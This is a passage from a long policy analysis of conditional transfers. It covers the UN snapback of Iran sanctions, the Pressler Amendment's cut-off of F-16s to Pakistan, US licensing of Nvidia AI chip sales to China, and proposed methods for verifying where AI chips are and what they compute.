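Any participant in the deal could start the process by notifying the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief, according to the text quoted by The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's rules. FDD (2020), a Washington institute that opposed the deal, explained that if no member had proposed a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Keeping the relief required nine of the fifteen votes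 and no veto from Britain, France or the United States, so Iran's supporters could not preserve it with a veto of their own.

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They could not wait much longer, because the snapback power was due to expire on 18 October and Russia would take over the Council presidency at the start of that month. They had a strong case on the facts. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) cites the IAEA's finding that Iran had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021. Iran had since enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and its stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted size.

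The E3 offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let inspectors return and accounted for its uranium. They did not think Iran had met those terms. On 19 September, only four Council members voted for a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes. The 30 days ended on 27 September.

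According to the E3, this brought back six resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010. They ban arms deals with Iran, freeze listed assets, forbid work on ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and require Iran to stop enriching uranium. They also provide for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to investigate violations. But snapback could not take back anything that Iran had bought after the arms restrictions ended in 2020, and Resolution 2231 protected permitted business under contracts signed before the sanctions returned.

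### A legal victory without an enforcer

China, Russia and Iran say none of this had legal effect. They argue that the E3 had broken their own commitments and so had no right to complain. The E3 had, for example, kept their own missile-related sanctions on Iran after October 2023, in response to Iranian breaches. In an August 2025 letter published by the United Nations (2025), Russia also argued that a complaint had to go through the deal's dispute procedure before it reached the Council. The E3 answered that they had started that procedure in January 2020. Iran replied that not all the participants had recognised this step and that the E3 had never exhausted the procedure.

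The resolution's wording favours the E3 because it depends on what the complaining state believes. The deal itself gives Russia more support, because a complaining state was supposed to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure. No court has settled the question. Most Council members side with the E3, and in March, June and July 2026 the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold meetings on the subject over Russian and Chinese objections. *Iran* (2026), by the independent research group Security Council Report, gives the details.

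The negotiators had kept the veto out of the decision to restore sanctions, but Russia and China could still obstruct enforcement. The sanctions committee works by consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the two countries opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. They also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The committee still had no chair in September. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate for another year. They could use the ordinary veto because the extension required a new Council decision.

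The United States now wants a monitoring panel outside the Council. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports an American claim that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. An independent panel could investigate such a claim. The likely model is the team that Western and Asian governments set up to monitor North Korea after Russia ended the UN panel there in 2024. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* mentions a version with France, Germany, Britain and the United States as members. Such a team could publish evidence, but Russia and China would not have to accept it.

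Inspectors have meanwhile lost track of Iran's nuclear material. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA has not had access to them since. It continued to inspect undamaged sites until a second round of strikes began in February 2026, after which it could visit only the Bushehr power plant. The last known stockpile included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, and nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is. In November the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

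Iran will not let inspectors return while the United States threatens to attack, according to an IAEA report to its members described in JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The four Western governments want the inspectors back first and say no technical obstacle prevents it. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* reported on 19 November that talks on a wider settlement were deadlocked. On 2 December Iran repeated in a letter to the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*).

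A smaller exchange in the summer had failed within weeks. On 17 June Iran and the United States signed an interim ceasefire that included a waiver of American sanctions on Iranian oil and 60 days of nuclear talks. On 7 July, after attacks on three ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the United States blamed Iran, revoked the waiver and bombed Iran again. The waiver was a cautious first stage because it was easy to withdraw. But the United States acted on its own finding about who had attacked the ships, which Iran had no reason to accept.

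### The Pressler cut-off

Sanctions on Iran returned after a 30-day procedure. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 barred American aid and government arms sales to Pakistan unless the President certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one. The President was the only verifier, and the amendment provided no partial penalty or procedure for challenging his finding.

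President Reagan signed the certificates while Pakistan was helping to arm the Afghans against the Soviet army. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush signed another certificate that October but declined to sign one a year later. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), his decision froze $570 million in military aid, though the administration still allowed private firms to sell Pakistan arms.

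Pakistanis suspected that the American standard had changed with the war. *The correct narrative on Pressler*, a commentary in Dawn, goes further, asserting that Pakistan accepted the amendment in 1985 on the understanding that the President would issue the certificates for as long as the aid package lasted. If so, American officials had privately promised a finding that the law required the President to make on the evidence. They could not guarantee that finding without making the condition meaningless.

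The cut-off blocked delivery of 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered. Sources differ on who had paid for them. The Arms Control Association's *US to Repay Pakistan for Undelivered F-16s* (1998) reports that Pakistan paid $658 million for the 28 aircraft. Senator Larry Pressler, in the Congressional Record (1995), said that Pakistan had paid about $650 million for 17 of them and that American taxpayers had paid for the other 11. Pakistan's contract also required it to pay storage costs on the goods it could not collect, until Congress let the President waive them.

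In 1994 the Clinton administration offered to release up to 38 of the frozen F-16s if Pakistan accepted a verified cap on its production of nuclear weapons material, subject to approval by Congress, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. These terms were better than the original law's, because Pakistan could stop production without first giving up the bomb it was thought to have. But Pakistan would not accept a cap that did not apply to India. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto asked for "either the equipment or the money back" (Los Angeles Times, *Pakistan Asks U.S. to Send F-16s or Refund Its Money*, 1995).

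Congress relaxed the law soon afterwards and released other equipment ordered before the cut-off, but *22 USC 2375* kept the ban on the F-16s. In December 1998 the United States agreed to pay Pakistan $326.9 million and provide $140 million in goods, including wheat. With an earlier reimbursement of $157 million, Pakistan got back $623.9 million, about 95 per cent of its $658 million, without interest for the eight years it had waited.

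By then Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India. Some members of Congress had argued that the amendment restrained the programme, and there is a little evidence for this. In 1992 Pakistan's foreign secretary said that the country had the components for a bomb but had frozen production. Inspectors never verified the freeze, and it may have had other causes. The cut-off did not make Pakistan give up the programme, and India's tests then gave Pakistan a reason to test its own weapons that outweighed the 28 aircraft.

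The amendment was probably more useful as a threat than as a punishment. Before 1990 Pakistan could keep American supplies by stopping short of possessing a nuclear device, or at least by leaving its possession in doubt. Once Washington believed that Pakistan had a device, Pakistan could regain the aircraft only by giving it up. Carrying out the threat did make later American warnings more believable, as supporters of a cut-off had argued in 1990 that it would. It also led Pakistan to ask for a refund clause when it bought F-16s again in 2006.

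### Do arms transfers buy compliance?

The Pakistani and Turkish cut-offs could be unusual, so political scientists have looked for patterns in larger numbers of cases. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms transfers to change what a recipient did. He coded each as a success or a failure and tested sixteen possible influences on the result. He used logit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success while holding the others constant. The United States was more likely to succeed when:

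- it offered promises or rewards;
- it wanted a change in foreign policy rather than domestic policy;
- the recipient had a civilian government;
- it supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms;
- it made the attempt in the first half of the Cold War, when it was generally more powerful.

The finding about market share supports Paul's view that dependence gives a supplier leverage. The finding about rewards is harder to interpret, because a supplier may save threats for recipients that have already refused an easier request. Threats would then fail more often even if they worked as well as promises in comparable cases. Either finding could also be due to chance, since if none of the sixteen factors tested had a real effect, about one would still be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold.

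Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, asked more broadly whether countries that received more American military aid cooperated more with the United States. They measured cooperation from a database of reported events between governments, and controlled for how similar the two countries' preferences already were. An earlier version, Tessman and Sullivan's *Bang for the Buck*, covers 1990 to 2004 and tests seven hypotheses with three kinds of statistical model, including simultaneous equations, which allow for the possibility that aid and cooperation affect each other.

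With limited exceptions, more military aid led to less cooperation. Tessman and Sullivan call this "reverse leverage". One explanation is that a recipient of heavy aid can infer how much the supplier needs it, and so feels free to refuse requests. They also found that when a recipient cooperated more, the United States tended to reduce its aid later. If recipients notice this, they have a reason not to cooperate too fully. Tying a fixed release to a milestone would remove that reason, provided the supplier kept to it.

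The two sets of findings are compatible because Sislin studied particular requests, while the later study measured general behaviour towards the United States, including on matters where Washington had asked for nothing. The years overlap only from 1990 to 1992, and grants are only one way to transfer arms. The later result may also partly reflect Washington's habit of spending most where relations are hardest to manage, a bias that statistical controls can reduce but not eliminate. Neither study compares staged releases with deliveries made all at once. A supplier can best apply these findings by asking for something specific from a recipient that depends on it, and should not expect a large aid budget to produce general goodwill.

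### Signs that a schedule is failing

Lateness is usually the earliest sign that a schedule is failing. A single late shipment proves little, but the schedule is in trouble when one side misses a deadline and the agreed consequence does not follow, or when the parties never agreed on a consequence. Under the Agreed Framework, each side built up a list of the other's delays and later used it to excuse its own conduct.

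A loss of access is more serious because inspectors also lose the evidence needed to repair the deal. If they cannot follow nuclear material for a year, they have to reconstruct what happened in the gap, and the recipient may refuse to help. A supplier should therefore pause the next stage after a blocked inspection, as it would after a failed one, even if it has no evidence of cheating.

Another warning sign is that the recipient develops a substitute for what it promised to give up or for what the supplier is withholding. North Korea's centrifuges, for example, were a substitute for its frozen reactors. A recipient that starts buying parts elsewhere is preparing to do without the supplier. The supplier's officials may also begin to certify compliance because they need the recipient for something else. The recipient then learns that the condition is negotiable and is likely to treat a later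 refusal as a betrayal.

What the supplier can do about any of these signs depends on how far the release has gone:

| Point in the schedule | What the supplier can still withhold | What it has already lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first delivery | Everything | Nothing, unless it has taken the recipient's money |
| Between stages | The next lot, new credit and training | Control over delivered weapons, except through parts and repairs |
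| At the last stage | The last lot and long-term maintenance | Most of its power to demand large concessions |
| After the last delivery | Parts, ammunition and upgrades | The power to bargain with new weapons, unless the recipient wants more |
| After transferring know-how | Later improvements | Control over what the recipient makes with it |

As Schelling advised, the supplier should answer a small breach with a small sanction. It should state what the recipient must do to have it lifted. The supplier might delay the next lot if a withdrawal is late, and cut off parts only if the recipient reverses the withdrawal. Snapback and the Pressler Amendment lacked these intermediate steps. The E3 had to restore every UN sanction or none, and after restoring them, they could not threaten to do it again.

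The contract should also settle what happens to money and goods if the release stops. The supplier could place the buyer's payments in an account held by a third country and draw on them only as each lot leaves port. If it cancels a stage, it would return the unspent money within, say, ninety days and pay for storage until it sells the goods elsewhere. This makes stopping more expensive for the supplier, but it prevents a disagreement over nuclear weapons or troops from leading to an eight-year dispute over a refund.

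## Conditional sales of AI chips to China

In 2025 and 2026 the United States let companies in China, its main rival, buy some of the chips that train and run AI models, but withheld the best ones. The sellers were private American firms, mainly Nvidia, and they needed export licences from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls goods with both civilian and military uses. Washington attached detailed conditions to the sales, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out.

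### Why the chips count as military technology

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a program that finds targets in drone footage. Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments both consider the technology "foundational to the future of military superiority". China can't easily make equivalent chips because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines needed to produce them.

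The American controls began on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes them as covering advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment. A chip needed a licence if it combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and kept selling to China. In October 2023 the bureau removed the connection speed criterion, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

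### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that even the H20 would need a licence, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion, mostly on chips it could no longer sell. The administration reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so the Chinese state may have taken a reciprocal step. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

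Lutnick had said on television that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. It sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

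On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. He said Xi Jinping had responded positively, but announced nothing that China would do in return. On the same day the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

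### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned Trump's offer into a licensing policy. Officials had previously reviewed applications to export such chips to China with a presumption of denial. Under the new policy, they would review applications case by case if the exporter met a list of conditions, but they could still refuse a license.

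The rule sets two limits on performance. A chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000, and it must exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory. Total processing performance is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. For the H200, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but this assumes that the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. Without that shortcut the figure is about 989 trillion:

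989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The advertised speed would give a score of about 31,700, well over the limit. The rule names the H200 as a chip that qualifies, which confirms that the lower speed is the right one to use. The same calculation for other chips, using their makers' data, gives these results:

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Within the limits? |
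|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

The H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20, and the B200 has more than twice that of the H200. The limit of 21,000 is just above the MI325X's score, which suggests that officials set it to fit products already on sale. The Defense Science Board would also have compared the chips with China's own. Outside estimates give Huawei's Ascend 910C a score of about 12,500, so a single H200 is only modestly more powerful. China's bigger problem is making enough chips, so the number it can import matters more than the quality of each one.

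For each chip, the rule limits the computing power exported to China to half of what American customers have received since the chip's launch. Nvidia would have to ship 1.2 million H200s to American customers before it could export 600,000. Because all past sales count, a chip that has been on sale for some time has a large allowance, which the exporter can use at once. The allowance then grows only as American customers buy more of the ageing chip. The rule sets no ceiling on the total computing power China may buy across all chips.

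The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise have served American customers. Officials can compare delivery dates, but they will find it much harder to establish what a factory in Taiwan would have made without the Chinese orders.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips there. It may test a representative sample, which it chooses itself, so an exporter can't submit only weaker chips. The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. Because the testing ends before the chips are shipped, it provides no evidence about who uses them.

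For that, the rule relies mainly on the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military users and describe how the buyer will guard them and screen its customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips' computing power, the exporter must give the bureau a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. Without the bureau's consent, a buyer that rents out chips must not share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Taken literally, that would stop the buyer from publishing the weights, which Alibaba and other Chinese companies often do.

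The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". But the rule gives American officials no right to enter data centres in China, where they have long needed the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit companies.

The 25 per cent charge is a separate tariff on imports, because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before going to China, and the government collects the tariff when they enter. The charge raises money without making the sale safer, and it gives the government a financial reason to keep approving licences.

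### What Washington did not ask for

The rule places many requirements on companies but none on the Chinese state. It also doesn't specify any reward for a good record, so a Chinese company that guarded its H200s perfectly would have no promise of a better chip, and the Chinese government would gain nothing by helping to enforce the safeguards.

The sales depended on the Chinese government even though the United States did not tie them to Chinese policy, because China controls imports and can forbid its companies to give a foreign government lists of their customers. China could also turn the chips away without breaking any public promise. The United States could instead have offered a first batch of, say, 50,000 chips and licensed more each time China let inspectors count the earlier ones. Defenders of the actual design could answer that the United States wanted revenue and Chinese dependence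 on American chips, not a concession, and that tying each batch to Chinese policy would have exposed Nvidia to every trade dispute.

### Why so few chips arrived

The day before the January rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had instructions to keep the H200 out. Beijing later allowed some of the chips in. In August Nvidia still described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

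*Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report published by Republic World, says Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If each chip sold for $30,000, the quarter's sales would amount to 80,000 chips, and the Hong Kong stock would be worth $18 billion.

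On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why.

Reuters attributes Beijing's restrictions to a desire to depend less on American technology. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese companies short of computing power want the H200 now, but the government also wants Huawei to have customers while it learns to make better chips. Companies could rent more advanced American chips abroad, which made them less likely to push for access to the H200.

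Nvidia had its own reasons to stop. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the previous week after revelations about his relationship with a former executive of a Singapore-based company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Members of Congress were demanding tighter controls. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the day Kress spoke. Beijing's restrictions best explain the low sales, but they were already in place, so the political trouble in Washington probably better explains when Nvidia stopped.

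### The November rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department had meanwhile moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Its October 2023 rule restricted exports of chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. That did not clearly cover a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became major importers of AI chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

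The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, with linked data centres counted as one. Each H200 counts for 15,800 units, so about 760 would reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar estimate of 750. About 330 B200s would also reach the threshold.

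The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. A data centre that begins to provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount needs a licence, and one that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Shopping and social media companies may still rent chips for the systems that recommend products or posts. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States, if the sender meets reporting requirements.

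In theory, the rule should strengthen Washington's bargaining position, because restricting a substitute makes a licensed H200 more valuable to a Chinese buyer. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But Washington did not offer to relax the restriction in return for anything, and Nvidia stopped selling the H200 a day later.

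The bureau also claims that the 2023 rule had prohibited such rentals all along. Companies that relied on its earlier advice have reason to object, and Chinese buyers may wonder whether the US government will reinterpret the conditions of their H200 licences too. The bureau's authority is also open to challenge, because it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and Congress had not passed that bill when the rule came out.

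On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the ministry also accused Washington of acting against understandings between Trump and Xi. Outsiders can't judge that accusation without knowing what the two leaders had privately agreed. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Their trade truce was due to expire in January.

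### The case for selling older chips

Supporters of sales expect Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips to keep writing programs for them, which would make it expensive to change suppliers later. Without Nvidia, Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself and could use the income and experience to improve its chips and eventually compete abroad. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes this as the best argument against tighter controls.

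The argument has some force, but Beijing has weakened it by protecting Huawei anyway. Dependence on chips also gives the supplier less power than dependence on fighter aircraft, because a data centre can use a chip for years without a steady supply of American spare parts. Nvidia can withhold software updates and newer chips, but AI models already trained will continue to work.

Sales also bring in money. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion worth would be $600 million. Nvidia's gain depends on whether it could have sold the chips to other customers or used the factory capacity for other products. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Kress said that demand for newer chips was strong enough that total revenue would not suffer. If she is right, selling more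 advanced chips to China would mostly change who buys them. H200 sales are more likely to add revenue, since fewer customers elsewhere want an older chip.

### The case against

Opponents argue that even older chips would add a lot of computing power. On the measure used in the rule, 600,000 H200s equal about 260,000 B200s, although they need more electricity and more connections to do the same work. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has probably increased its output since, but the stock in Hong Kong was three times Kessler's figure.

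A condition against military use is also hard to enforce, because even if every H200 stayed in a civilian data centre, someone could give the army a copy of a model trained there.

Smuggling makes matters worse. Allen told NPR that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, including military AI research organisations. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A recent study described by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in Chinese models' published weights that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. On 1 December, Huang conceded to lawmakers under oath that some chips had been diverted to China, but denied knowingly selling to customers who would divert them.

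Some people argue that legal sales reduce the demand for smuggled chips. That may be true of H200s, but it is less likely for Blackwells, because buyers willing to break the law still have a reason to smuggle the better chip.

### Blackwell in two or three years

In Shenzhen in November, Trump called the H200 old and suggested that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China. He said he would allow it "in two years or three years", when American companies had something better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. His term ends in January 2029, so a later president might have to make the decision.

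This delayed release would keep China behind the leading American chips, but Trump tied it to American progress rather than to China's conduct. If Beijing believes him, it can expect to get Blackwells by waiting, so it has less reason to accept H200s or make concessions now. Washington could make the delay more useful by offering to release Blackwells earlier in return for verified safeguards on the H200s already in China.

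Congress may take some of that choice away. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. All three still needed to pass as part of the defence bill.

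If the ban became law in December 2026, its minimum period would end in June 2028, a few months before the earliest date Trump suggested. The Business Times reports that the AI Overwatch Act would also let Congress block licences, much as it can block arms sales. That would stop a president from trading advanced chips for an unrelated favour, but would also make it harder to trade them for a concession that Congress might want.

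## Verifying commitments about AI

The January 2026 chip rule leaves most of the checking to the buyer. If the United States and China released chips or models to each other in stages, each would want better evidence than the buyer's own checks on five questions, all of them harder to answer than how many F-16s are at an air base.

| Question | With missiles or aircraft | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | The items are large, and satellites can see many of them | The chips are small, numerous and indoors, though a working chip can answer a signal |
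| What are they computing? | The design of a weapon reveals most of its purpose | The same chip can run a shopping site or train a banned model |
| Which model is running? | Inspectors can usually recognise the type | Two models look alike from outside, and copying one leaves nothing missing |
| Who is using it? | Usually the armed force that keeps it | Possibly thousands of remote customers, some hidden behind other companies |
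| Are there hidden facilities? | Bases need runways, crews and test flights | Any building with enough power and cooling will do |

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes solved similar problems by measurement. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons emitted by the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system is harmful. Uranium also carries evidence of how far it has been enriched, whereas computations leave no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) note in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Most proposals therefore try to collect evidence while the computation is running.

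### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If *t* is the total delay and *p* is the shortest time in which the chip could compute its reply, the greatest possible distance is

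*d* = *c*(*t* − *p*)/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a signed reply after 11 milliseconds, and signing takes at least one. The signal had at most 10 milliseconds to travel out and back, so even at the speed of light the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip is not there or on the mainland beyond it. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which makes the realistic limit about 1,000 kilometres. Servers in other cities can set limits in the same way, and the chip must be in the area that satisfies all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using internet providers' records as a further check.

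A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or a congested line. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a cheater could lengthen the delay by rerouting traffic or shorten it with fast private cables. The private cables would fool only a verifier who had assumed ordinary internet speeds. Rerouting can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore, but it can make every reply too slow to show where the chip is, so the rules would have to treat persistently slow replies as a failed check.

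A rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only once a data centre has installed and connected the chips, so it would have revealed nothing about the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong.

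The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass with the annual defence bill, would accept inspections, company declarations or signal checks. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the company had already confirmed that its Fleet Intelligence software can show which country a chip is in.

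The secret key is a weak point because someone with the chip in a laboratory might extract it and put it in a decoy, which would go on answering from Singapore after the real chip had left. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Its program makes parts of the chip race to update a counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s, ran the program 480 times, and compared some of the results with a register built from the rest. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

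However, each run of the program takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal can travel to the other side of the world and back in about 0.2 seconds. A cheat who made the program run 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres along a fibre cable. Tee and Happel acknowledge that a faster program would defeat the check. They also have not shown that the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or changes temperature.

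A simpler check would work like the missile depot example described earlier. Officials would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would barely disrupt a data centre, because a study of 1,056 chips found that about 0.45 per cent already needed replacing each year. The embassy would need staff who could recognise a replica or a switched serial number.

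### Checking what the chips compute

A developer could keep records that let an outside verifier repeat part of a training run. It would save the model's weights every few hours, along with the data and code used in between, and send the verifier a hash of each file, a short number calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The verifier would later choose a few intervals at random, load the saved weights from the start of each, repeat the calculation and check whether it produced the next saved version. Repeating 1 per cent of the run would take roughly 1 per cent of the original computing.

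The developer would not want to show its weights to a rival, so the repeat would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order". AI chips may also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the verifier has to allow for small differences, and a cheat may be able to hide something in them.

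The verifier would also have to account for all of the chips' time, because even perfect records of permitted work would not rule out other work on the same chips. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H200s for a 30-day month, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. If checked records cover 6.5 million of them, 700,000 are unexplained. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H200 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the unexplained hours could supply about 10²⁴ operations. Whether that is enough for a banned training run depends on the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and the four that set a limit on training would ban runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or (in two cases) 10²⁷ operations.

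Verifiers can partly establish which model is running by comparing hashes. If the weights in a safety test and the weights in public use have the same hash, they are identical. Some chips can also run an agreed test in a sealed part of the hardware, which hides the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state, and think that the tests still measure too little.

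To identify who uses the chips, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that sellers search company records for hidden owners and that auditors compare the computing each cloud customer receives with what it declared. They rate both methods as moderately effective. Comparing a customer's stated purpose with its known business is easier, but they expect it to be less effective.

### Monitoring the network

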